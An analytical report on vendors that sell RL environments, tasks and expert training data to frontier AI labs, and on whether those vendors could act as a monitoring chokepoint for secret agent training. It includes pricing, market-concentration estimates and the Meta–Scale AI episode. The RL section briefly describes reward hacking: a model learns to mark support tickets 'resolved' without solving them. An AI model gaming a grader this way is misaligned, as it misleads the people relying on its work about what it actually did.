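# Data and Environment Vendors as a Monitoring Chokepoint for Frontier AI

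## What AI labs buy from data and environment vendors

Data and environment vendors sell AI developers material for training models after pretraining, the initial training on ordinary text. The best known are Surge AI, Mercor, Scale AI, Turing and Handshake, and many newer startups build simulated software for models to practise in. Their main customers are frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A lab might order a working imitation of a spreadsheet program, a few hundred tasks to do in it, and a way to grade the results. The trade matters for AI regulation because it moves part of training outside the lab, where vendors' staff and contracts provide a record of it.

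### Training after the first pass

A large language model is a neural network, a set of simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network and adjusts the weights so that it predicts the next word better. The model can then continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or finish jobs. Post-training covers all the developer's later changes to the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, found that earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more data, but that since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) says that OpenAI built o1, o3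 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of its progress therefore came from post-training alone.

In the simplest kind of post-training, called supervised fine-tuning, an expert writes demonstrations of good answers and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more probable. Another kind uses preference ratings. People pick the better of two answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then trains the main model to produce answers the second model rates highly. For years vendors staffed such work with large crowds of ordinary workers. A speaker from Mercor says in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that in the run-up to 2024, labs began to want engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers who could build tests and practice settings in teams.

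Labs use those practice settings for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and the developer changes the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An RL environment is the simulated setting in which the model acts, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a code repository with tools. A task consists of an instruction given in that environment and a grader, which may be an automatic test, a written rubric or another model. A trajectory is the record of the model's steps and tool calls in one attempt.

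SemiAnalysis, the research firm that also published Kourabi and Patel's article, divides an RL system into three parts. A generator runs the model on the instructions and records what it does, the environment returns a reward for each attempt, and a trainer uses the attempts and rewards to update the weights. No one supplies the right sequence of steps in advance. The model produces its own training data as it goes, which is why Auriel W, who worked on RL for Google's Gemini models, strongly criticizes faulty environments in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*. One example is a customer-support simulation that gives a reward whenever a ticket changes to "resolved", so the model learns to click the button without solving the customer's problem. A lab that finds such a fault late may have to throw away the training run.

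### One purchase, step by step

Vendors rarely name a client or publish what they deliver, but interviews, vendors' case studies, and one academic project that documented all its parts make it possible to piece together an order for a spreadsheet environment.

Dagher's *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (2026) describes how a lab runs experiments to find what its model still cannot do, then goes back to the vendor for material to fill the gap. If the model is bad at spreadsheets, for example, the vendor's engineers build a clone of a spreadsheet program, with working formulas and menus, and fill it with realistic files. People who use spreadsheets for a living then work on it as contractors. Kourabi and Patel say that such contractors design the tasks, write the expected solutions, specify what earns a reward and sometimes grade the model's attempts. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister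 på att träna AI*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS, reports that Mercor advertises $60 to $180 an hour for finance specialists, compared with an average of $31 for AI trainers generally.

The academic project, *Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), gives the clearest example of a single task. It has 5,928 tasks and uses Microsoft Excel itself rather than a clone. Each task has an instruction in plain English, one or more starting workbooks, a correct final workbook and a list of the cells to be graded. The model never sees the correct workbook or the list. It works through tool calls that find cells, inspect a range, fill in a formula or delete rows. When it stops, the grader opens the edited file in Excel, recalculates it and compares the listed cells with the correct version. Text has to match exactly, and numbers may differ by a small tolerance. The reward is 1 if every listed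 cell matches and 0 otherwise.

The training method, GRPO, has the model try the same task several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25, so the successes are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. The weight update then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the task contributes nothing to the update. GRPO also penalizes the model for drifting far from where it started.

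Vendors therefore have to tune difficulty to the model. In interviews that Barber and Denain published in January 2026 with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, several people wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 tries. One suggested retiring a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Turing's *Building Production-Ready RL Gyms for Commercial Agent Workflows Across 4 Platforms* describes how one vendor tunes difficulty. Turing built replicas of four sales programs, including HubSpot and Calendly, and wrote more than 100 tasks for them, over 50 of which required work in all four programs. It ran each task three times and aimed for a difficulty at which current models often fail.

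Turing shipped each replica as a Docker container, a software package that runs the same way on any machine. The container held the imitation program, its sample data, the tasks, the scripts that check them, and an interface through which the client's training system collects pass or fail results. Some orders also include finished examples. Turing's *Building a hard-tier RL task suite for real-world codebase exploration* reports that engineers did every task in a set of over 1,000 code-reading tasks by hand while an authoring tool recorded their tool calls, evidence and conclusions. Vendors call such a recording a gold trajectory, and a lab can use it to check the grader or for supervised fine-tuning.

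After buying an environment, a lab runs many copies of it at once. Kourabi and Patel report that labs reuse the clones they have bought to train later models, and that they keep the logs of earlier runs and use them in other stages of training.

The gains from one such package can be modest. Chi and colleagues trained a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and its score on a public spreadsheet test rose from 12.0% to 23.4%. Better instructions and tools raised the score to 19.3% before any RL, so RL accounts for 4.1 of the 11.4 points gained. RL also cut the average attempt from about 20 turns to about 11. The training tasks came from a general help forum, but the model's score on a separate set of 1,660 professional tasks also rose, from 8.4% to 17.2%, with the largest gains in finance and none in real estate.

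### What Epoch AI's interviewees reported

Barber and Denain's study is the usual source for prices in this market. They had calls with nine people and got written answers from nine more, at environment startups, frontier labs and "neolabs" (younger model developers such as Cursor). Four others checked their account without adding to it.

Their interviewees described three uses for an environment: reinforcement learning (RL), benchmarking and supervised fine-tuning. RL is the main one. An employee of one startup estimated that requests for it were 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarking, which uses the same tasks to measure a model without training it. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on trajectories that solved the task. It needs only one good trajectory, while RL needs a range of good and bad ones. A founder said that labs trailing the leaders lean towards fine-tuning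 because large RL systems are hard to build. Sellers often do not know which use a client intends.

| What the lab pays for | Reported price | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000; $20,000 in rare cases | Several interviewees |
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis, cited by Barber and Denain |
| Replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
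| A contract | Often six to seven figures a quarter; $300,000 to $500,000 in contracts one person had seen | Founders and a neolab researcher |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price | Two founders, independently |

A spreadsheet environment can support hundreds of tasks. At these prices, 300 tasks would cost $60,000 to $600,000 and the spreadsheet clone another $20,000 to $300,000, so in most cases the lab would spend more on tasks than on the clone. Exclusivity could push the total past $4 million. The newsletter ChinaTalk explained in November 2026 that labs pay for exclusivity to keep rivals from training on the same products and to keep their post-training recipes confidential.

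Barber and Denain compare the price of a task with the cost of the computing used to train on it, which they put at about $2,400 per task, citing Mechanize, a company that sells RL tasks. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) reached that figure by multiplying 500,000 tokens (the word fragments a model produces) per attempt by a retail price of $15 per million tokens, then by 64 attempts per training run and five runs. But 500,000 was a forecast of attempt length a year ahead. With the 100,000 tokens they were seeing in August 2025, the cost is $480 per task. Their conclusion, that a lab wastes computing by training on cheap tasks, also suits a company that sells expensive ones. The argument still seems right in direction, because labs spend far more on computing than on data. Barber and Denain cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed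 spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

Mathematics and coding tasks came first because their answers are easy to check. By the time of the interviews, the growth was in enterprise workflows, such as filing an expense report, building a pivot table or updating customer records. One founder expected them "to explode this year". Interviewees also wanted longer tasks that run across several programs. They worried most about reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task, and about keeping quality up as volume grows. A founder said that finding experts is easier than managing them. Interviewees also described labs building more of their own material, partly to avoid vendors' margins.

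This evidence is all informal. The study appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter for opinionated or informal pieces, which does not represent the organisation's views. The interviewees are anonymous and were not sampled systematically, and many sell the product whose price they were quoting. Some of the figures now look firmer than they did originally. Dagher, for example, cites Epoch AI for the $300,000 cost of a high-fidelity Slack-style clone, but the original figure is one person's recollection.

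Later reporting supports this trend. In China, 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the country's data companies, described demand moving from labelling towards tasks, environments and graders. Its sources quoted 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a trajectory of user behaviour and around 10,000 yuan for a fully recorded piece of office work. Inc. Russia, citing Business Insider, reported in October 2026 that the startup micro1 planned to spend $1 billion within a year on companies' internal data, which it would resell to AI developers. Among other methods, micro1 freezes a firm's records at a certain date and sells them as a simulated workplace.

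### Purchases as a sign of agent training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight, and warns that their autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm. If governments responded by allowing developers to build tools and narrow systems but banning autonomous general agents, an overseer would need a way to detect a developer training an agent in secret. Counting chips or measuring electricity can reveal that a lab is training something large, but it is a poor guide to what the lab is training. Purchases might be a better guide. For example, if a lab claimed to be making a translation tool but ordered thousands of long tasks spanning email, calendars and customer databases, an overseer would have reason to question the claim.

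Monitoring frontier AI through these vendors would work only if they were a chokepoint, a stage of supply with so few providers, and so hard to avoid, that watching or restricting them affects every buyer. The idea depends on five conditions.

1. There are few sellers. A monitor can follow a handful of firms closely. If orders scatter among dozens of startups, a developer can pick one that nobody is watching.
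2. Clients are identifiable. Someone outside the deal has to be able to connect an order with the lab that will train on it, including when a subsidiary or a reseller does the buying.
3. Orders are informative. Their content has to separate forbidden training from the permitted kind. The spreadsheet tasks of Chi and colleagues show the difficulty, because the same 5,928 tasks could produce a narrow spreadsheet assistant or go into the mix for a general agent.
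4. A monitor can reach the sellers, through law, contract or voluntary cooperation. A vendor in a country that refuses to take part is out of range however much it knows.
5. Buyers cannot easily do without the sellers. Chi and colleagues had coding agents construct the correct workbooks from forum posts, with no human experts, and a lab with something to hide could try the same.

Dagher comes close to asserting two of these. He writes that vendors serve "only a handful of well-known customers", and that years of repeat orders have concentrated know-how in a few firms that labs would find too costly to leave. But his aim is to stop American vendors from selling to Chinese developers, and a sales ban requires a stronger chokepoint than monitoring does.

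Low coverage, meaning that only a small share of a developer's agent-training inputs passes through vendors a monitor can see, weakens a cutoff more than it weakens monitoring. If a lab buys 40% of its agent tasks and makes the rest, and monitored vendors supply half of what it buys, coverage is 20%. Cutting off those vendors would leave the lab with 80% of its material. Watching them could still work, because one revealing order may be enough to start an inquiry. If the lab acquired its tasks in ten batches, and each had an independent 20% chance of coming to the monitor's notice, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But a developer that knew which vendors were being watched would take its sensitive orders elsewhere, so the chances would not be independent and the real chance of detection would be lower, possibly much lower.

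## How concentrated the vendor market is

Dagher writes that four US companies hold more than 75% of the market, but he gives little support for the figure. If it is right, it nearly establishes the first condition, that there are few sellers. The vendors' revenues are also hard to add up, because nearly all the vendors are private and their figures come from leaks, fundraising announcements and outside estimates.

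Many of the estimates come from firms with an interest in the result. Contrary Research, which published detailed profiles of the main vendors in 2026, belongs to a venture capital firm. *Who Will Win the RL Environment Market*, from Wing, another venture capital firm, forecasts the winners among environment startups. Sacra, which researches private companies, publishes revenue estimates on pages such as *Mercor*. Investors benefit when a market looks large and its leaders look hard to displace, so their figures deserve the same skepticism as a seller's.

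### The large sellers

Mercor began in 2023 by matching programmers in India with American startups. It now recruits doctors, lawyers, bankers and engineers to write tasks, grade models' answers and build environments. Its revenue is the best documented in the trade because reporters saw its financial documents. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for 2025. About 91% of the half-year's revenue came from makers of foundation models, the large general models that other companies build products on. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

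In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced a run rate of $3 billion the same day. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) also reports his figure of $250 million in gross sales for the latest month, which annualizes to $3 billion. Both sales figures come from the company, which was selling shares at the time.

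Surge AI sells labelled data, preference ratings, rubrics and environments. Edwin Chen founded it in 2020 with his own savings. Contrary Research reports that by August 2026 Surge was marketing environments as its biggest product. It recruits its workers through a subsidiary, Data Annotation, whose website does not mention Surge. Surge reported revenue of $1.2 billion for 2024 and has published no newer figure. No outside investor has set a price for the company. Forbes estimated its value at $24 billion in September 2025. Surge was discussing a share sale at a $30 billion valuation but had announced no completed round by August 2026.

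Scale AI, founded in 2016, built its early business on labelling data for self-driving cars and later supplied OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of it in June 2025, which implies a value of about $29 billion, and several of Scale's other large clients then left. Contrary Research puts Scale's 2024 revenue at $870 million, while Sacra's *From Annotation To Expert Infrastructure* puts it at $1.5 billion, more than 70% higher. Both figures predate the Meta deal, so they are weak evidence of Scale's current place in the market.

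Handshake was a job site for college students for a decade before it began selling training data in 2025. The labs wanted access to its network of 18 million students and alumni. The Information, citing two people familiar with Handshake's finances, reported in 2026 that its AI-training business had close to $1 billion in gross annualized revenue, up from $550 million in January and between $5 million and $10 million twelve months earlier. Sacra estimates the figure at $1.1 billion for April. Handshake's last known valuation, $3.5 billion, dates from January 2022, three years before it sold any training data, so it doesn't reflect this business.

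Turing also started in recruitment, placing software engineers with companies. It moved into training data after OpenAI hired it in 2022 to help train Codex, a model that writes code. It now sells coding tasks and the replica business programs described in the previous section. Contrary Research puts Turing's annual revenue at about $300 million but doesn't say when Turing reached that figure. Malaysia's sovereign wealth fund, Khazanah Nasional, led a funding round in March 2025 that valued Turing at $2.2 billion.

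### Smaller vendors and environment startups

Companies beyond the five large vendors also use the expert-recruiting model. According to Contrary Research, micro1, founded in 2022, increased its gross run rate from $100 million to $500 million in the eight months to August 2026. It had taken only $41.6 million from investors, who valued it at $500 million in September 2025. Sacra estimates that AfterQuery, a younger seller of expert-made data, had annualized revenue of about $100 million in April 2026. Wing also lists Invisible, which sells expert labour to the same labs, among the vendors with more than $100 million in revenue.

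Other startups started with environments rather than labelling. Fleet sells the software a lab needs to run environments, including tools for evaluation and for running many experiments in parallel. Sacra's *Labor and Distribution Edge over Fleet* estimates Fleet's annualized revenue at $60 million in April 2026. Mechanize sells RL tasks, and Contrary Research names it as one of the main specialists but doesn't give its revenue or valuation.

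Prime Intellect runs an online hub for environments and pays bounties to people who build them. It raised $130 million in July 2026 and reported annualized revenue of more than $100 million, a figure that does not separate environments from the computing power it also rents out. Wing estimates that there are roughly 20 young environment companies, all between their first outside investment and their first large round.

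### Where the 75% comes from

Dagher credits the figure to "one industry count" and applies it to "this market". He does not name the count, the four companies or the year, or say whether the count measures revenue, contracts or something else. "This market" is also unclear. The sentence follows a passage about simulated workplaces and expert demonstrations, so it could mean environments, expert-made data, or everything that training-data firms sell.

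Without those details, nobody can check the 75% figure or tell what it measures. Dagher's case for a sales ban doesn't depend on the figure being exact, but a monitor deciding which firms to approach needs their names.

Whether the vendor market looks concentrated can depend on how broadly it is defined. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) documents AI training-data deals from 2020 to 2025 and finds "persistent market fragmentation". Those deals range from per-unit licensing to commissioned work, a much wider trade than custom tasks for agents. Contrary Research looks only at what frontier labs buy and finds that this business has "concentrated around a handful of vendors". Both findings can be true, but the narrower market is the right one for a monitor, because buying a newspaper archive is little evidence that a lab is training an agent.

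Estimates of the market's size also vary. Contrary Research cites $2.6 billion for data labelling in 2026, and Wing puts traditional labelling at roughly $5 billion. Slator's *The Data Industry Making LLMs Ready for the Real World* starts from $9.3 billion for a broader "data-for-AI" market.

Contrary Research also makes its own estimate of $35 billion to $70 billion. It starts with the roughly $700 billion that the largest American cloud companies plan to invest in 2026, assumes half is for computing, and assumes spending on data equals 10% to 20% of that half. The 10% to 20% ratio comes from the chief executive of Turing and refers to AI developers' budgets, but the calculation applies it to cloud companies' construction budgets. Mercor's $3 billion run rate would be 115% of the smallest of these market estimates and 4% of the largest, so any quoted market share needs to specify the total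 used.

### Two ways to measure concentration

Dagher's figure is a four-firm share, the combined share of the four largest sellers. It is easy to understand but doesn't show how those four divide the business. Antitrust authorities therefore prefer the Herfindahl–Hirschman index when they review mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share, so a large firm counts for much more than several small ones with the same total. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred firms with 1% each score 100. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

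If four firms hold 75% of the market in equal shares, each has 18.75%, and together they contribute about 1,406 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (4 × 18.75²). The other 25% adds the most if a fifth firm is as big as each of the top four and a sixth has the remaining 6.25%. That brings the index to about 1,797, just under the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market.

If one of the four holds nearly all of the 75%, the index approaches 75², or 5,625, more than three times the threshold. A split of 45%, 15%, 10% and 5% gives at least 2,375. A combined share of 75% is therefore possible both in a market of roughly equal rivals and in one dominated by a single vendor.

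If four vendors of equal size lead the market, a monitor needs access to all four to see three-quarters of sales, but it would still see more than half if one refused. If a single vendor dominates, the monitoring scheme depends almost entirely on that vendor's agreement.

The 75% figure, even if correct, combines every buyer's spending, so a monitor at those four firms could see a smaller share of any particular lab's orders. A developer with something to hide could place all its orders with the vendors that make up the other 25%. On Wing's estimate of a $5 billion market, those vendors' sales are worth $1.25 billion a year, or 625,000 tasks at $2,000 each, the top of the usual price range.

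### What the published revenues give

The vendors' reported revenues allow a rough calculation of concentration, but the result reflects flaws in the data as much as the market itself. The table treats the nine vendors above with a published revenue figure as the whole market. For Mercor, it uses Sacra's June 2026 run rate of $2 billion, because most of the other recent figures date from the spring and summer.

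| Vendor | Annual figure | What the figure is | Share of the nine | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2.0 billion | Gross run rate, June 2026 | 32.6% | 1,065 |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | Revenue, 2024 | 19.6% | 383 |
| Handshake | $1.0 billion | Gross run rate, 2026 | 16.3% | 266 |
| Scale AI | $870 million | Revenue, 2024 | 14.2% | 201 |
| micro1 | $500 million | Gross run rate, August 2026 | 8.2% | 67 |
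| Turing | $300 million | Annual revenue, undated | 4.9% | 24 |
| AfterQuery | $100 million | Run rate, April 2026 | 1.6% | 3 |
| Prime Intellect | $100 million | Run rate, July 2026 | 1.6% | 3 |
| Fleet | $60 million | Run rate, April 2026 | 1.0% | 1 |

The top four vendors hold about 83% of listed sales, and the concentration index is about 2,010. Both figures are too high because the list leaves out Invisible, most of the environment startups, and every vendor that has published nothing. The four-firm share would drop to 75% if the missing firms together sell $630 million a year, and to 66% if they sell $1.5 billion.

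The figures in the table also measure different things. Surge's and Scale's are two years old, from before Meta's deal with Scale, while Mercor's is a run rate based on a single month in 2026. Because a run rate annualizes the latest month, it can be much higher than actual revenue for a company growing this quickly. Sacra puts Mercor's run rate at $760 million at the end of 2025, but its sales that year were about $361 million. In the first half of 2026 it sold $614 million, or $1.23 billion at a yearly pace, while its June run rate was $2 billion.

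Gross revenue also distorts the comparison, because Mercor counts everything its customers pay, then passes most of it on to the people who do the work. According to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, Mercor pays out about two-thirds, and its gross margin rose from 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. At 33%, Mercor would keep about $670 million a year of its June run rate. Surge's $1.2 billion probably also includes workers' pay, since Contrary Research lists that pay as Surge's highest cost, but few vendors say whether their figures are gross or net.

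Changing Mercor's figure alone, with the other eight left as they are, moves the result a long way.

| Figure used for Mercor | Mercor's share | Four-firm share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross run rate, October 2026: $3.0 billion | 42% | 85% | 2,470 |
| Gross run rate, June 2026: $2.0 billion | 33% | 83% | 2,010 |
| First half of 2026, doubled: $1.23 billion | 23% | 80% | 1,770 |
| June run rate after contractors' pay: $0.67 billion | 14% | 78% | 1,740 |

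The last row shows what happens if Mercor's net revenue is compared with its rivals' gross revenue, an easy mistake when one source reports gross figures and another reports net. Mercor falls from first place to fourth, and the index crosses the antitrust threshold.

Outlets also introduce errors when they copy one another. The Information wrote that Mercor's half-year revenue was 70% higher than its revenue for all of 2025. 茄子 reported this as 70% growth over the same period a year earlier, which would make Mercor's growth look far slower than it was.

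The four-firm share is more stable than the index. It stays between 78% and 85% in every row, so Dagher's figure is at least plausible for expert labour and tasks sold to AI developers. The calculation can't confirm it, because nobody knows how much the missing vendors sell.

### New entrants and mergers

The leading vendors change quickly, so a monitor would need to keep updating its list of them. A list drawn up at the end of 2024 would have included Scale, Surge and probably Turing. Mercor then had annualized revenue of $34.6 million, by Sacra's estimate, and Handshake had not entered the business. Eighteen months later, Mercor had the largest published revenue of any vendor, and Handshake's was close to $1 billion.

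Contrary Research thinks micro1's growth shows that a newcomer can copy the expert-recruiting model with little capital. A new vendor needs a large pool of educated people, a way to screen them and a lab willing to place a first order. A monitor would therefore have to update its list of vendors at least every year.

Mergers, however, are making the market more concentrated. Mercor bought Sepal AI, which builds environments, in February 2026 and announced in July that it was buying Deeptune, a startup that designs them. Handshake bought Cleanlab in January to move into evaluation and environments. Each purchase leaves one fewer independent firm to monitor and moves environment work into companies that already supply several frontier labs.

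According to Sacra, large firms such as Surge, Mercor and Turing have an advantage because they already have contracts with the big labs. They can add an environment to an existing order and price it low, since they earn money on the labour around it. Fleet has to win the labs as new customers. Scale is also bundling environments with labour, and says that nearly half its new training projects involve RL environments, according to Sacra's *Competitors Bundling Environments and Labor*.

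### Are environments less concentrated than expert labour?

Wing describes about 20 environment startups "on relatively similar footing". In labelling and expert data, it counts roughly three vendors with more than $1 billion in revenue and over five with more than $100 million. Barber and Denain also point to software companies as suppliers. These companies know their own products better than any outside firm that builds clones of them, and Barber and Denain think that partnerships such as Anthropic's with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, or OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe probably involve some joint work on environments or tasks.

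Concentration by revenue depends on how much of the large vendors' income comes from environments, which they don't publish. If 20 startups split the segment equally, each would hold 5% and the index would be 500. If one large vendor had half of all environment sales and the 20 startups split the rest equally, the index would be 2,625, higher than in the whole-market table above. Both cases are plausible. If a vendor the size Surge was in 2024 earned a third of its revenue from environments, that would be $400 million, more than six times Fleet's estimated total.

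The environment market is probably still less concentrated than the data market, because startups were already selling environments when the large vendors entered. That is bad for monitoring, because a monitor can learn more about an agent in training from a finished environment, with its simulated software and long tasks, than from a batch of graded answers.

Wing forecasts that the 20 or so startups will shrink to three to five leaders by 2030, with one or two well ahead, because it expects labs to prefer a few trusted partners that take part in their research. Wing is an investor looking for a few big winners, so it has an interest in the market consolidating. Contrary Research, also an investor, says labs use several vendors at once and can easily move orders between them. If so, labs have less reason to settle on one or two suppliers than Wing supposes.

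### A few labs buy most of it

The buyers are more concentrated than the sellers. If 91% of Mercor's half-year revenue came from foundation-model companies, its other customers paid about $55 million in total. Sacra's *Surge AI* attributes Surge's revenue growth mainly to about 12 frontier labs. Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024, an eighth of Surge's revenue, and Google's contract grew to more than $100 million a year. Scale's revenue was similarly concentrated around 2019, when, according to Wing, more than 80% of it came from roughly five companies developing self-driving cars.

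For environments alone, Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026) describes Anthropic as apparently the largest buyer, spending tens of millions of dollars a year on vendors focused on coding and computer use. Wing expected that spending to grow three to five times in 2026. Even fivefold growth would keep the total below $500 million, less than half the $1 billion a year that Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending. Because Wing's estimate covers only some vendors and the $1 billion was only under discussion, the two figures show little more than that Anthropic spends heavily.

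Having few buyers can make the market easier to monitor. Contrary Research says that most of Surge's clients also hold contracts with its rivals, so a monitor with access to two or three large vendors might see part of what nearly every frontier lab orders, even if it saw only a minority of total sales.

But the same concentration gives the labs power over their suppliers. The Information notes that Mercor's business would be at risk if OpenAI or Anthropic switched to a rival, and a vendor in that position will hesitate to volunteer information about a client. Surge has blamed its secrecy on clients' demands for confidentiality.

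The pattern may not last. Mercor has told investors that startups and large ordinary companies will bring in more of its revenue than foundation-model makers by 2028, and that the model makers' share will fall below a third by 2030. These forecasts come from fundraising material for a company whose dependence on a few labs worries investors. Still, Foody says Mercor's customers have more than doubled in a year, to over 100. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) quotes him on the plan to sell ordinary businesses the same training and evaluation services that Mercor developed for frontier labs. If the plan succeeds, banks and retailers will also order agent tasks, and a monitor will have to pick out the orders that matter from hundreds of similar ones.

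## What the Meta–Scale AI deal revealed about clients

The second condition for a chokepoint is that someone outside a deal can tell which lab is buying. Confidentiality terms normally prevent that. But within nine days of Meta buying nearly half of Scale AI in June 2025, reporters had published the name of Scale's largest customer, what it spent, and the reported plans of three other clients to cut back. The episode is a rare chance to check how much information becomes public when a vendor's clients are alarmed, and how far an overseer could trust that information.

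### Nine days in June

On 10 June, Albergotti (2025) reported in *Meta's $15 billion investment in Scale AI comes with a hidden perk*, citing two unnamed people, that a big part of Meta's money was tied to future work, so the investment was partly an advance payment for training data. He also reported that Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, would stay on as chief executive, but two days later Scale announced that Wang was going to Meta.

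Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale, put Meta's investment at $14.35 billion, which press reports round to $14.3 billion, $14.5 billion or $15 billion. According to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), the 49% stake carried no votes, and only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were expected to follow Wang to Meta. He was to help lead Meta's work on "superintelligence", AI more capable than people, and keep a seat on Scale's board. Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive.

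Clients immediately began to pull away from Scale. By the following Monday, Reuters had published *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say*, which cited five people familiar with the matter. They said that Google planned to pull all its key contracts from Scale and had spent the week talking to several of Scale's rivals. Microsoft was reportedly backing away too, and one source said that Elon Musk's xAI was looking to leave. OpenAI had reportedly decided to pull back several months earlier. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment, and xAI did not reply.

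At the VivaTech conference in Paris on 13 June, however, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had said that OpenAI would keep working with Scale as one of many data vendors. "We don't want to ice the ecosystem," she said, because acquisitions were bound to happen. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*, reported the remark on 16 June, so some accounts give that date.

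On 18 June, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company was ending its work with Scale AI (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Is Phasing Out Its Work With Scale AI After Meta Deal*, 2025). The spokesperson said that the wind-down had begun before Meta's investment and that Scale had met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs.

Scale published its fullest reply, *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025), the same day. In it, Scale promised that Meta would get no access to its internal systems or to customers' confidential information. It said that it kept each customer's data isolated, that Meta would face the same restrictions as any other customer, and that Wang would take no part in daily operations and would step aside where his interests conflicted. In an open letter, Droege insisted that Scale was neither changing its business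 nor winding down. *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025) reports a 1 July interview in which he repeated the message and said that Meta, a customer since 2019, had "no preferential access".

### Google's share of Scale's revenue

Reuters' sources said that Google spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, when Scale's revenue was $870 million. Google therefore accounted for about 17% of Scale's revenue. Google had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025, and Scale would have needed about $1.16 billion in revenue that year for Google's share to stay the same.

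Google's share depends on which of three revenue totals is used. Sacra's estimate of $1.5 billion for 2024 would make it 10%. A Scale spokesperson later told CNBC that the company had made close to $1 billion, which would make it about 15%. The 17% figure is the best of the three because Reuters got both the spending and the revenue from people close to the same deal. But the $200 million comes from a single source, and neither company confirmed any of the numbers.

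Scale was also only one of Google's suppliers. Google had a contract with Surge AI worth more than $100 million a year. If that contract overlapped with the $150 million at Scale, Scale received at most 60% of what Google spent at the two firms. An overseer with full knowledge of Google's account at Scale would still have missed a large part of the data Google bought from outside.

### What became public and what did not

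The clients' names were already public. When Axios reported the deal on 13 June, it described Scale as known for labelling data for all the major AI developers, including Google and OpenAI. The leaks added the amounts involved, how the clients ranked, and which way the business was moving.

| Client | What came out in 2025 | Who said it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Largest customer; about $150 million in 2024, about $200 million planned for 2025; leaving | Unnamed people, to Reuters |
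| OpenAI | Spent far less than Google; a small part of its own data needs; leaving | Unnamed people, to Reuters; then OpenAI's spokesperson on record |
| Microsoft | Backing away | Unnamed people, to Reuters |
| xAI | Looking to leave; project called "Xylophone" on hold | One unnamed person, to Reuters; contractors, to Business Insider |
| Meta | Customer since 2019; had paid in advance for future work, amount unknown | Droege on record; two unnamed people, to Semafor |

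Nobody disclosed which tasks any of these companies had bought, for which models or for what purpose. On Google's use of the data, Reuters said only that it helps develop the models behind Gemini, Google's rival to ChatGPT. That description covers nearly everything Google does with large language models, from a chatbot that summarizes email to an agent that works unsupervised for hours.

The amount a client spent doesn't show what kind of system it was training either. Reuters wrote that one expert annotation could cost as much as $100. At that price, Google's $150 million would have bought 1.5 million annotations, or 75,000 RL tasks at $2,000 each, the top of the usual price range. A developer training a chatbot might place the first order and a developer training an autonomous agent the second, but a reporter who saw only the invoice total could not tell them apart. Real spending was probably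 a mixture, and in 2024 most of it would have gone to annotation.

VnExpress, citing Business Insider, described three contractors whose work on xAI's Xylophone projects had stopped after the deal. The contractors knew what they had been doing each day, but an outsider can't learn anything about the model from the project name alone.

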